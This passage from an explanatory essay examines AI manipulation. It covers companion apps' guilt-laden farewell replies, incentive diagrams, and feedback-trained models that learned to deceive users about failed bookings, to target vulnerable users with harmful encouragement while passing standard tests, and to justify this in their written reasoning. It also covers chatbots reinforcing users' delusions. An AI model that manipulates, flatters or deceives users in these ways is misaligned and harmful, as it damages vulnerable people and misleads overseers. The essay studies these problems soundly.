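El-Sayed and colleagues take a similar step for AI. They call an output manipulative if it is likely to change what users believe, prefer or do, by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to make their decisions worse or less autonomous. Because a loss of autonomy is hard to find in a transcript, the paper lists six psychological mechanisms of persuasion and, under each, features of a model that contribute to it. It also ranks the mechanisms by how likely they are to cause process harm.

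| Mechanism | Examples of contributing features | Risk of process harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | False authority, misrepresenting what the system is | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Stirring up guilt or fear, gaslighting, threats | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | First-person language, simulated emotion | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Flattery, sycophancy, statements about a relationship | Intermediate |
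| Alteration of the choice environment | Defaults, framing, cherry-picking | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Remembering details, adapting to the user's views or mood | Lower |

Words such as "I" and "me" encourage the user to attribute inner states to an AI system, and the system's simulated emotion can then produce a feeling in the user. In research that El-Sayed and colleagues cite, guilt made people more likely to agree, whereas anger sometimes made them argue back. The paper places human-like features in the middle of the ranking because a system that has them can still give honest, factual arguments.

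Guilt appeals are among the manipulative strategies, so they rank higher. If people expect to feel guilty about refusing, they may comply to avoid the feeling. A reviewer would look for text that links the user's choice to someone's suffering, then check whether the link is real. For example, it is fair to remind a user that a neighbour is waiting for a lift the user promised.

Cherry-picking means presenting only some of the relevant facts, so that the user focuses on those and overlooks the rest. The investor's assistant does this, and its omissions, unlike a guilt appeal, aren't visible in the text.

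The list makes reviewing easier, but reviewers still have to use judgement. "I feel sad when you go" could count as simulated emotion, a statement about a relationship or a guilt appeal, and the risk level depends on which label the reviewer chooses. El-Sayed and colleagues offer the ranking to help decide which mitigations to develop first, and say it is inexact. Much of their evidence also comes from studies of people influencing people, or of robots. A feature from the table is a reason to look more closely at a conversation, but does not by itself establish manipulation.

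### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

The closest evidence to the companion user's case comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School working paper by De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025). They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. In three sets of conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, and among some of the longest, more than half contained one.

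The researchers then tested six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. No real people acted as users, although the paper's abstract refers to "real farewells". OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a farewell chosen at random from a prepared list and recorded the app's next reply. They collected 200 replies per app, starting a new account or conversation each time so nothing carried over. Two of the researchers coded the replies and agreed almost perfectly.

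They sorted manipulative replies into six tactics:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon (34% of the manipulative replies)
- implying that leaving hurts the chatbot, which they call emotional neglect (21%)
- pressing the user to answer a question (20%)
- hinting at something the user will miss (16%)
- describing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm (13%)
- carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye (3%)

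The shares add up to more than 100%, so some replies must have combined tactics. Five of the six apps gave manipulative replies, at rates of 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. None of Flourish's 200 replies was manipulative, so a companion app can evidently accept a goodbye without manipulating the user.

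These replies came after only four exchanges, so they don't depend on a long relationship. Not all of them are clearly manipulation. A friendly host might say "You're leaving already?" On three of the apps, the researchers also chose popular characters, so some of the arm-grabbing may be part of a role that a real user would have chosen for that behavior. The study doesn't establish whether the replies came from the models' training, the companies' instructions to them, or something else.

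### How the replies affected people

In the main experiment, 1,161 adults each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4, and then said goodbye when the software told them to. Jessie replied with either a kind goodbye or one of five tactics taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

After the kind goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 further messages. All five tactics kept them longer. The most effective was the hint, in which Jessie said there was "one more thing" to say before they left. People then stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Emotional neglect ("I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!") had the smallest effect on time, with people staying for 42 seconds and sending 0.93 messages. The abstract's claim that manipulative farewells raise engagement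 "by up to 14×" refers to the number of messages.

De Freitas and colleagues also asked participants what they felt when they read the reply. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the extra engagement under any tactic. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint. Anger was associated with extra messages under every tactic, but not with extra time, which suggests short bursts of protest. The researchers then read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. After the emotional neglect line, 54% answered politely and 21% pushed back. One participant reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

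The experiment shows that a single sentence can delay someone's departure, even if the person doesn't enjoy the delay. It is weaker evidence that manipulation caused the delay. The reply that wished people a peaceful day didn't need an answer, whereas the other replies gave people something to respond to, and no group received an ordinary friendly question. Participants also said goodbye because the software instructed them to. They had no plans to leave for, such as an evening with friends, and a delay of half a minute or so mattered little to them.

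In a later experiment, 1,137 people each rated one of the replies. They found all five tactics more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The emotional neglect line raised their stated intention to stop using the app from 46 to 70 on a 100-point scale, but the hint, which had held people longest, did not raise it. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that a tactic has no effect.

### Is the companion user's app manipulating her?

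The bypassing definition fits her case badly, because she reads the message, understands it and responds out of concern for others, much as Jones's voters responded out of faith. El-Sayed and colleagues take a related idea from Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby that fits better. Some influence counters reason by stirring up a feeling that a person is aware of but that conflicts with their considered judgement. Her case matches this description if she had decided that the weekly evening was good for her but stayed in because the message upset her.

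On the trickery account, the assessor would ask whether she has a false belief. If she thinks the app suffers while she is out, she is probably wrong, although that depends on whether AI systems can have emotions. If she treats its sadness as fiction, she believes nothing false. The assessor may be able to tell which is true of her from what she has told the app or her friends.

Her guilt is easier to judge, because the assessor doesn't need to know what the app can feel. Even if the app were sad, she wouldn't wrong it by spending one evening a week with friends, just as she wouldn't wrong a human friend. Guilt strong enough to keep her at home would be unwarranted, like Janice's guilt about her holiday. The assessor would still have to establish that she felt guilty, since she may instead have been curious about what the app would say next or been enjoying herself.

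The message also puts mild pressure on her, of the kind Faden and her co-authors described, by making it awkward to leave. The polite answers in the farewell experiment suggest that people feel some of this awkwardness even towards a chatbot they met 15 minutes earlier. The pressure on any one evening is slight, since she only has to close the app.

The message could also be ordinary warmth. Friends say they will miss each other, and nobody calls it manipulation. Much depends on what else the app says. If it says it will miss her, wishes her a good evening and later asks how it went, it isn't making it hard for her to leave. Friends' sadness also varies with the occasion. If the app expresses the same sadness whether she leaves for ten minutes or two weeks, she can't tell from its words how much her absence matters, and they give her no good reason to stay.

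Repetition could make the message weaker or stronger. After a few months she may hear it as a formula, like "take care", and stop reacting to it. But pressure can also build up, as it does with nagging, where the fiftieth request for a phone probably counts as nagging even though the first didn't. Michael Cholbi, whom the encyclopedia cites, adds that people whose resistance has worn down may form intentions that no longer reflect their considered values. If she went out as usual for two months and then began to stay in, that would be a reason to take the pressure more seriously than the wording of any single message suggests.

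The farewell experiments don't show which of these possibilities is right. De Freitas and colleagues compared conversations of 5 and 15 minutes, with 1,160 participants, and found that the hint worked equally well after both, but they did not repeat this test with the emotional neglect line. They had also doubted in advance that guilt would matter in a single short chat, because guilt usually arises between people who are already close. The absence of a guilt effect among people who had just met Jessie is therefore weak evidence that guilt wouldn't affect someone who has talked to the same companion every day for half a year.

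An assessor could learn more from the dates. The most important evidence is what the app said on evenings when she was due to meet her friends, what she replied, and whether she went. If she started skipping those evenings before the app first said it was sad, or kept skipping them in weeks when it said nothing like that, then guilt and pressure from the message would be a poor explanation for her staying in.

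## Can a system manipulate without intending to?

Perhaps nobody at the company behind the companion app decided to make users feel guilty. The message about sadness may have emerged from training, and the company may have kept it only because users stayed longer. The company could then argue that manipulation requires intent, that AI systems have no intentions, and that its app therefore can't manipulate anyone.

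Even if this conclusion is right, the app could still harm its users, and someone could still be to blame. A loose roof tile has no intentions, but it can injure a passer-by, and the owner of the roof may be responsible. Still, the argument would clear the app of manipulation, which is a serious charge, and both of the argument's assumptions look reasonable at first.

### Whose intention?

The simplest answer is that people have the intention even if the software doesn't. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing an intention to an AI system based on what its designers want, what the product is for, what the user wants, or what effects are foreseeable.

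This is enough in the investor's case, because someone wrote the secret instruction and named in it the product they wanted to sell. An assessor who has the instruction doesn't need a theory of machine minds. The donor's case looks innocent partly because the donor wanted the assistant to argue for giving.

The companion user's case is harder. *Manipulation and the AI Act* quotes a chatbot's publicity, which promises users "an actual emotional connection". Publicity like this shows that a company wants its users to become attached, but not that it wants them to give up evenings with friends. The company may have foreseen that some would. Calling that foresight an intention uses the word too loosely, because people foresee many things they don't want.

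With automated testing, a company can choose a goal without choosing the method its product uses to reach it. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, describes software that shows different versions of a design to different visitors and then automatically adopts the more successful one. The website's owner wants sales and may never look at the winning version, which could contain a well-known manipulative trick. Suppose the companion app's operator wants longer sessions and tests farewell messages in this way, measuring how long users stay. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the hint about "one more thing" kept people much longer than a kind goodbye did, so the test might well select it without anyone intending to use that method.

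### Intention as a pattern of behaviour

The claim that AI systems have no intentions is plausible if intentions are conscious mental states, but less so if they are patterns in how a system chooses its actions. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in the second way. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if, had another action guaranteed the same outcome, the agent would have had no reason to prefer the one it took.

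In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway. Destroying the car was a side effect, even though he knew it would happen, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway.

An observer can apply a version of this test without knowing a system's goals, by making an outcome certain in advance and checking whether the system changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, getting the user to call for help was a reason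 for the original answer.

An assessor could rerun the investor's conversations with an added line saying that the investor has already bought the pension. If the assistant then stops praising the pension, the praise was probably aimed at making the sale. In the inventor's case, the added line could say that he has already resigned. If the assistant still agrees with him about his colleagues, its agreement wasn't aimed at getting him to resign.

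But the added line may change more than the outcome. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. More likely, the extra sentence made the request look suspicious. An assessor would need to fix the outcome in several ways and see whether the result holds.

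Ward and colleagues also acknowledge that their behavioural definition may attribute intentions to a very broad range of systems. They prove that the definition matches intention as judged from an agent's own beliefs and goals, but only if the agent chooses optimally however its circumstances change. They argue that GPT-4 came close enough to this standard for the test to be useful, but that claim is open to dispute.

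The functional reply therefore shows only that a system can behave as if it were steering a user towards a goal, and that an assessor can collect evidence of this. It won't satisfy someone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious intention, but that person then has to explain why it does.

### Is an intention needed at all?

Requiring intent of some kind is attractive because it excludes accidents. Klenk gives the example of a very tall person, who may intimidate others without trying to. It would be odd to call this manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also includes a purpose when it describes manipulation as influencing someone "in order to achieve a goal" without their full awareness or understanding.

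But these considerations support only the claim that a manipulator must have an aim, not the further claim that the manipulator must intend to trick or pressure someone. A man who sulks until his partner cancels her plans wants her to stay at home, but he may never have thought of sulking as a way to keep her there. Marcia Baron's view fits this case well. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports that, for Baron, a manipulator need not be aware of any intent to manipulate, and that intending to achieve some aim is enough if the person is reckless about how to achieve it.

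This would also cover an operator that automates its testing and doesn't care which farewell message wins. It is less clear how it would cover the software. If being reckless means disregarding a known risk, a company can be reckless, but calling a chatbot reckless again raises questions about machine minds.

Klenk's account avoids this problem. He holds that influence is manipulative if it is meant to be effective but the aim of revealing reasons to the person doesn't explain why that method was used. He compares manipulators to bullshitters in Harry Frankfurt's sense, who don't care whether what they say is true. Manipulators don't care whether their influence helps the other person see what they have reason to do.

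The aim can be a designed function rather than a mental state. The function of a "watch next video" button is to get people to watch the next video. If its function doesn't also include showing them why the video is worth watching, Klenk's account classifies it as manipulative. The account also covers nagging, which was a problem for definitions based on concealment or trickery. The teenager keeps asking for the phone because asking works, whether or not the parent has a good reason to buy it.

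In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, an undated draft, Klenk writes that someone who influences others properly would have chosen a different method if the one they used had not revealed reasons. He imagines a politician who cares nothing about the environment but gives voters good arguments for protecting it because this will get her elected. He thinks she manipulates them, because she would have dropped the arguments if something else had worked better. But he thinks a marketer who puts up a poster about a medicine's real benefits can avoid being manipulative without caring about the readers' goals. The difference must be why each of them chose to give reasons, which an assessor could rarely tell from the speech or the poster.

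The draft's second condition is that the chosen method must actually reveal reasons. Taken literally, this means a sincere teacher whose explanation only confuses the class would count as a manipulator, which seems wrong.

The account may also be too broad, and Klenk concedes that it risks counting all generative AI as manipulative. If training rewards a model only for predicting text or winning approval, none of its sentences has the function of revealing reasons, not even a correct answer about train times. A defender could reply that raters often reward accuracy, so giving people good reasons becomes part of the function of an assistant's answers. But this would be true of some systems and topics more than others, while the draft treats manipulation as all or nothing.

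The donor's case shows the same difficulty. If the assistant kept telling stories about one child because they had worked before, it chose them for their effect. On Klenk's account this seems to be manipulation, even though the donor asked for persuasion and the stories are true. Klenk can consistently reply that manipulation isn't always wrong, and that lovers, for example, may manipulate each other legitimately. But calling the assistant manipulative is then a much weaker accusation.

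The account is more useful as a source of evidence. Klenk suggests comparing what a system said with what it would have said if it had aimed to reveal reasons. An assessor could give the same model the inventor's messages and instruct it to help him find out whether his suspicion is true. If the new replies include requests for evidence and innocent explanations, and the original ones almost never did, the original system was probably not choosing its replies to help him judge.

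### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe four axes along which definitions of manipulation by AI systems differ: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They don't try to settle on one definition.

A system has an incentive to manipulate users if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. It may never act on that incentive, perhaps because it never tried manipulation during training. It may also acquire manipulative habits without this incentive, by imitating the novels and web pages in its training text.

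They use "intent" to mean that some reasoning or planning about an objective lies behind the behaviour. They include it to separate systematic patterns from accidents. A system that tries out random replies during training will occasionally produce a manipulative one, and they think a definition that counts this as manipulation is too lax. They add that there is no agreement on how to measure intent or how much of it should count.

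Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They call an influence persuasion if people know about it and accept it, and coercion if people know about it but don't accept it. An open guilt trip fits neither description well, so this axis has the same problems as the hidden influence view.

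Assessing harm requires a baseline, and there may be several. For the companion user, it could be no app, a competitor's app, or the same app without the sad message. The app might leave her less lonely than having no app would, but worse off than the same app without the message. Deciding which changes are harmful also involves value judgements, especially about political beliefs. Carroll and colleagues still reject counting all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises, for example, is supposed to change what pupils believe.

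### How training can reward changing the user

The incentive axis is the easiest to define precisely. Carroll and colleagues do this with causal influence diagrams, which show what a system decides, what it is trained to maximise, and the causal steps between the two.

A diagram for a chat assistant has a square for its reply in the first session, a circle for the user's state (their beliefs, mood and reliance on the assistant) and a diamond for the reward. An arrow runs from the user's state to the reply, because the assistant responds to what it knows about the user. Arrows also run from the reply and the user's state to the reward, because approval depends on both.

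The second session can be drawn with the same three shapes, plus an arrow from the first reply to the user's state in the second session. This arrow represents the assistant's lasting effect on the user. It creates a path from the first reply, through the user's changed state, to the second reward. An instrumental control incentive is a path of this kind, from the system's action to its reward through the user's state.

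A path to reward through the user's state doesn't show that the system will do anything bad. A good tutor also improves a pupil's exam result by changing the pupil's state. Whether the system benefits from changing the user, and in which direction, depends on the size of the rewards.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that honest replies get an approval score of 0.6 in every session. Replies that encourage dependence get 0.5 in the first session, because the user finds them a little clingy, and 0.8 in each later session, because the user has come to rely on the assistant.

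| Sessions counted | Honest replies | Encouraging dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.7 |

If training counts only the first session, honest replies earn more reward than encouraging dependence does. Over *n* sessions, honest replies earn 0.6*n* and encouraging dependence earns 0.8*n* − 0.3, so encouraging dependence earns more once there are two or more sessions. Training often gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. In a very long relationship, honest replies would still earn more here if each session counted for less than a third as much as the one before.

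Training on single sessions does not necessarily avoid the problem, because the developer also has to decide which version of the assistant to release. If it compares average approval over ten sessions, the version that encourages dependence scores 0.77 and the honest one 0.6. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that a company's repeated retraining and adjustment of a recommender system may favour long-term manipulation, even if each round of training uses only short-term results.

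An assessor would have to check the example's assumption that dependence raises approval, since some users may resent relying on an assistant and rate it lower. The diagram is more reliable for ruling out intention as Ward and colleagues define it. They prove that such intention requires the same sort of path, so a system whose reward can't depend on the user's later state has no reason of this kind to change that state.

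### What models learned from user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether models act on such incentives. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by 2024 standards, on approval from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users with a problem such as drug use approved of replies that supported the behavior. In another, users disliked hearing that a booking had failed.

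Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage the drug use and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. It started from a safety-trained version that rarely did such things, and nobody instructed it to manipulate.

The most relevant result for judging a single relationship comes from the therapy setting, where only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from background information and gave them that encouragement, while giving the rest appropriate advice. It did so even when the background did not describe them as gullible. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. An assessor who tests the inventor's assistant with an average user's questions could therefore miss how it treats users like the inventor.

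Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination.

Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out private reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even where it planned to deceive them. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so this doesn't establish what the model intended. The researchers think training had distorted the reasoning so that it justified whatever earned a reward. Assessors should therefore not treat kind motives in an assistant's written reasoning as a defence.

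These experiments don't confirm the ten-session example. The simulated conversations had only one or two assistant replies. When the researchers tried to train over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They also acknowledge that the simulated users were unrealistic in places.

Meta then tested a related method on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies would receive a heart emoji, and used its predictions as part of the reward for versions of Meta's chatbot. They compared these with a version trained without the heart reward, using at least a million user messages for each. Giving hearts a small weight in the reward raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. Hearts remained rare, at a little over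 one per thousand replies.

The increases were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Replies became more cheerful, but helpfulness scores fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the larger one. The model that predicted hearts also seemed poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. That would matter to someone like the inventor, who needs to hear whether his claims are true.

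The most heavily optimised version also began to say goodbye unprompted, because users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. This is almost the opposite of what De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. Training for user approval therefore doesn't have to produce a clingy system. The result depends on which signal the developer rewards, so an assessor should ask exactly what that signal is.

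Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more hearts were more likely to return in the second week. They also suggest trying other signals, such as retention and trust. If retention were rewarded, the reward would depend directly on the user's later state. Their results concern reactions and the quality of replies, so we can't tell from them whether anyone became dependent on the chatbot or changed their beliefs.

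The inventor's assistant may never have received a reward for anything the inventor did. Paid raters may have liked agreement, and training may have turned their preference into a habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this mechanism mathematically. In its idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Agreement with a false belief becomes more common exactly when agreeing replies have a higher average factor than correcting ones. When training is weak, this means that agreeing replies earn more reward on average.

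The effect also depends on how uncertain the model was beforehand. Suppose, for illustration, that training triples the odds that a model agrees with a user rather than correcting him. A model that agreed half the time will then agree 75% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time will agree about 3% of the time. An assistant probably has firm knowledge about basic physics but none about what the inventor's colleagues say in their meetings, so a bias towards agreement could have a large effect on how it responds to his suspicions about them.

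Shapira and colleagues trace the bias towards agreement to human preferences and show that stronger optimisation can amplify it. They report that agreement often earned a higher reward in their computational experiments, and that behaviour shifted in every configuration they tried. They also derive a penalty for agreement that would stop training from increasing it, so a developer that knows about the problem has at least one possible remedy to test.

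### The inventor's assistant and who is responsible

The views give different answers about the inventor, partly because they ask about different parties.

| What manipulation requires | Did the assistant manipulate the inventor? | Whose conduct to examine |
|---|---|---|
| A person's intention to trick or pressure | Not as the case stands, since nothing suggests anyone wanted to mislead him | Anyone who gave the assistant such a purpose |
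| A functional intention | Possibly, if it agreed in order to win approval; his resignation was probably a side effect | The developer and operator, who built and deployed it |
| An aim and recklessness about the method | Arguably, if the company sought approval and disregarded a known risk | The people who knew about the risk |
| Indifference to revealing reasons | Yes, if it agreed because agreement pleases people, whether or not it helped him judge | Whoever decided what training rewarded |

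People remain responsible for the software under all of these views. Carroll and colleagues say that attributing intent to a system does not absolve its designers. The responsible people may also work for different companies. For example, a developer may have trained a fairly balanced model that an operator then instructed to be supportive at all times. If the inventor himself told the assistant to stop arguing with him, that instruction explains some of its agreement, but a company could still have foreseen that distressed users would give such instructions.

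The argument that AI systems can't manipulate fails, mainly because manipulation seems to require an aim but not a deliberate plan to trick or pressure someone. It doesn't follow that the inventor's assistant manipulated him. If the assistant just tended to agree with everyone, calling the developer careless seems more accurate than calling the assistant manipulative. The charge of manipulation would be stronger if the company had trained the assistant on feedback from users like him, or had chosen its current version because such users kept coming back.

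To tell these situations apart, an assessor would need the company's records showing what it rewarded, over how many sessions, and whether it used the inventor's own ratings. The training date also matters, because a developer that trained on user approval in 2023 could more plausibly say it didn't expect the assistant to exploit vulnerable users than one that did so in 2026, after researchers had published experiments showing how this can happen. Internal test results or complaints that reached the company before the inventor resigned would be even stronger evidence, because they could show that the company knew about the risk while he was still talking to the assistant.

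## When the system strengthens what the user already believes

The inventor came up with the suppression theory himself, and the assistant agreed with it 300 times. Philosophers devised most definitions of manipulation for cases where one party introduces an idea to another. An assessor therefore has to ask whether agreement can change someone who already holds the belief, and then whether that change is manipulation.

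### The proposed feedback loop

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose that a user and a chatbot can push each other towards a stronger version of the same belief. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. Applied to the inventor, the loop would run as follows:

1. His colleagues hold a meeting without him and he suspects a motive. People tend to give more weight to information that fits what they already think, and to reason towards conclusions that comfort them, so he describes the meeting to the assistant in a way that favours his suspicion.
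2. The assistant agrees, because its training rewarded agreement. It also adapts to the conversation and takes up his vocabulary and his picture of the colleagues.
3. He treats the reply as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider. Chatbots sound fluent and confident whether or not they are right, and users typically underestimate how sycophantic they are.
4. He states the theory more firmly the next time. His message becomes part of the text from which the assistant produces its next reply, which makes further agreement more likely.
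5. He begins to feel that the assistant understands him better than other people do. He talks to them less, so they have fewer chances to tell him he is wrong.

There is evidence for several of these steps individually, but the loop as a whole is a hypothesis. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative and say they don't know how common the loop is.

The researchers simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played an employee whose team had not invited them to lunch, and another copy played the chatbot. Paranoia in a chatbot message predicted paranoia in the user's next message (a coefficient of 0.37), and the user's paranoia predicted the chatbot's (0.45). But no human took part, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot to adopt one of six personas, some of which reinforced paranoia. The simulation therefore shows that the loop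 can occur between two language models, but it is far from showing that people respond this way.

### A test on real conversations

A chatbot might strengthen a person's delusion, or it might only echo a delusion that would have taken the same course anyway. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) compared these two explanations using 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots.

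A language model labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which every delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades at a constant rate. The user and the chatbot can each influence the other's later messages and their own, which gives four paths. The statistical model fitted the data much better with the path from chatbot to user than without it. With so many messages, though, even a weak influence could be statistically significant, so the sizes of the effects are more informative.

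| Path | Turns until half of one message's effect is gone | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot to user | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User to their own later messages | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

Users had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on itself was the largest on average, which suggests that once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. If that is right, calling the assistant a mirror is misleading, because its replies are partly shaped by its own earlier ones.

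Mehta and colleagues don't claim to have proved causation. Their method shows that one party's messages help predict the other's, but something outside the chat, such as a sleepless night, could affect both. Most of the participants whose chatbot they could identify had used GPT-4o, now an old model, and many came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. The effects also fade over turns, so they can't explain a belief that lasts for months. Stored memory or the user's own conviction would have to carry the belief from one session to the next.

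*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) counts a chatbot's message as delusional only if it explicitly endorses something impossible or extremely implausible. The inventor might not qualify for such a study, because colleagues do sometimes suppress each other's work.

### How much weight the user gives to agreement

*Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) treats a chatbot's replies as testimony. The effect of testimony on people's beliefs depends on how reliable they think it is and how firmly they already hold their own view.

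A made-up calculation shows how agreement can mislead someone who reasons well but is wrong about the assistant. Suppose the inventor initially gives his theory a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. He assumes the assistant would agree with him 80% of the time if he were right and 40% of the time if he were wrong, so each agreement doubles the odds. If he treats the replies as independent, five agreements raise his estimate from 20% to 89%. But if the assistant would agree 90% of the time in either case, its agreement is not evidence for the theory, and his estimate should still be 20%.

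Morrin and colleagues suggest that several settings, which they call dials, affect this perceived reliability. Memory lets the assistant bring back earlier themes, so a theory seems to develop across sessions. A warm tone may make its statements seem more dependable, and a tendency to agree may make the user more certain. They present these effects as hypotheses and leave open whether the effects occur mainly within one conversation or build up over long use.

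Some experimental evidence supports the claim about warmth. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants agreed more with a warm chatbot when its answer was wrong. The effect of a confident tone seems less simple. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found the largest overall changes in belief after detailed replies that expressed medium confidence, so a measured tone isn't enough reason to clear the inventor's assistant of manipulation.

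Companies can change most of these settings centrally, and Morrin and colleagues propose recording major changes as if they were interventions in a study. If the operator switched on memory in the third month, an assessor could compare how certain the inventor sounded before and after. A similar shift among many users on the same date would be much stronger evidence than one user's history.

### Beliefs that the user and the system build together

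In the loop, a belief passes back and forth between the user and the system and grows stronger. In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Osler (2025) thinks this description still separates the two too sharply. She starts from the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking and remembering can happen partly outside the head. The standard example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook in place of his memory. On this theory, if someone writes a wrong address in the notebook, the error is in Otto's memory.

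A chatbot can do the notebook's job, but it also replies as a companion would. Osler argues that this companionship makes the user feel that somebody else sees things the same way, which a notebook can't do. The user and the chatbot form the resulting false beliefs together, rather than one passing them to the other.

This is a conceptual argument illustrated with cases, and it doesn't show how often such beliefs arise. It avoids the objection *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) raises against the comparison with *folie à deux*, that the comparison oddly attributes a psychosis to the AI. Dohnány and colleagues say they apply "belief" and "delusion" to a chatbot only as shorthand for the role it plays.

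Based on Osler's view, an assessor could also list the details of the inventor's theory and trace who introduced each one. The assistant didn't plant his suspicion, but after 300 conversations the theory may include motives, alliances and a timeline that he never mentioned at the start. If most of these details first appeared in the assistant's replies, the assistant did more than agree with him.

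### Two documented cases

In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Osler recounts that he had spent weeks discussing the plan with a companion on the Replika app that he called Sarai. When he told it that he was a trained Sith assassin, a figure from *Star Wars*, it responded with affirmation and assured him that he was "well trained" and that the plan was viable. An English court decided the case in 2023. Chail had a clinical diagnosis that included delusional thinking, so the chatbot is only one possible influence on what he did.

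Nautilus' *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026) describes the other case, that of a 26-year-old woman who came to believe in 2025 that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. ChatGPT told her that she wasn't crazy and was "at the edge of something". Within hours she was in a psychiatric hospital. Her delusions cleared up there on antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

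Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, list this as the first published clinical case of new psychosis associated with AI. They report that she relapsed when she returned to the chatbot after stopping her antipsychotics. Either the return to the chatbot or the end of the medication could have caused the relapse, since the two came close together. The cause of her recovery is unclear too, because her doctors had also stopped a stimulant she was taking.

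Neither case involved months of steady use. Augustin and colleagues cite a press report about a 47-year-old man with no history of mental illness who spent over 300 hours talking to a chatbot. His case is closer to the inventor's situation but less well documented.

Morrin and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Characterizing the spiral*, urge caution about causes. People in the reported cases often had a history of mood instability, isolation, insomnia or a tendency to psychosis. Heavy use at night and loss of sleep often accompanied the growing conviction, and either might destabilise someone whatever the chatbot said. The causation may also run the other way, since a person whose world is starting to feel frightening may turn to a chatbot for reassurance. Morrin and colleagues conclude that AI use is usually better seen as triggering, prolonging or forming the background to a change in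 belief than as its sole cause.

For the inventor, this means finding out when the changes began. If colleagues or relatives noticed his conviction growing before he began using the assistant heavily, the assistant probably didn't start the process, though it may have prolonged it. Breaks in use, such as a holiday without his phone, are also informative. Morrin and colleagues note that conviction weakens in some people when they stop using the chatbot for a while, and persists in others.

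### Experiments with sycophantic replies

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can randomly choose which users the system agrees with. They can't ethically try to produce delusions, so they study ordinary opinions and quarrels.

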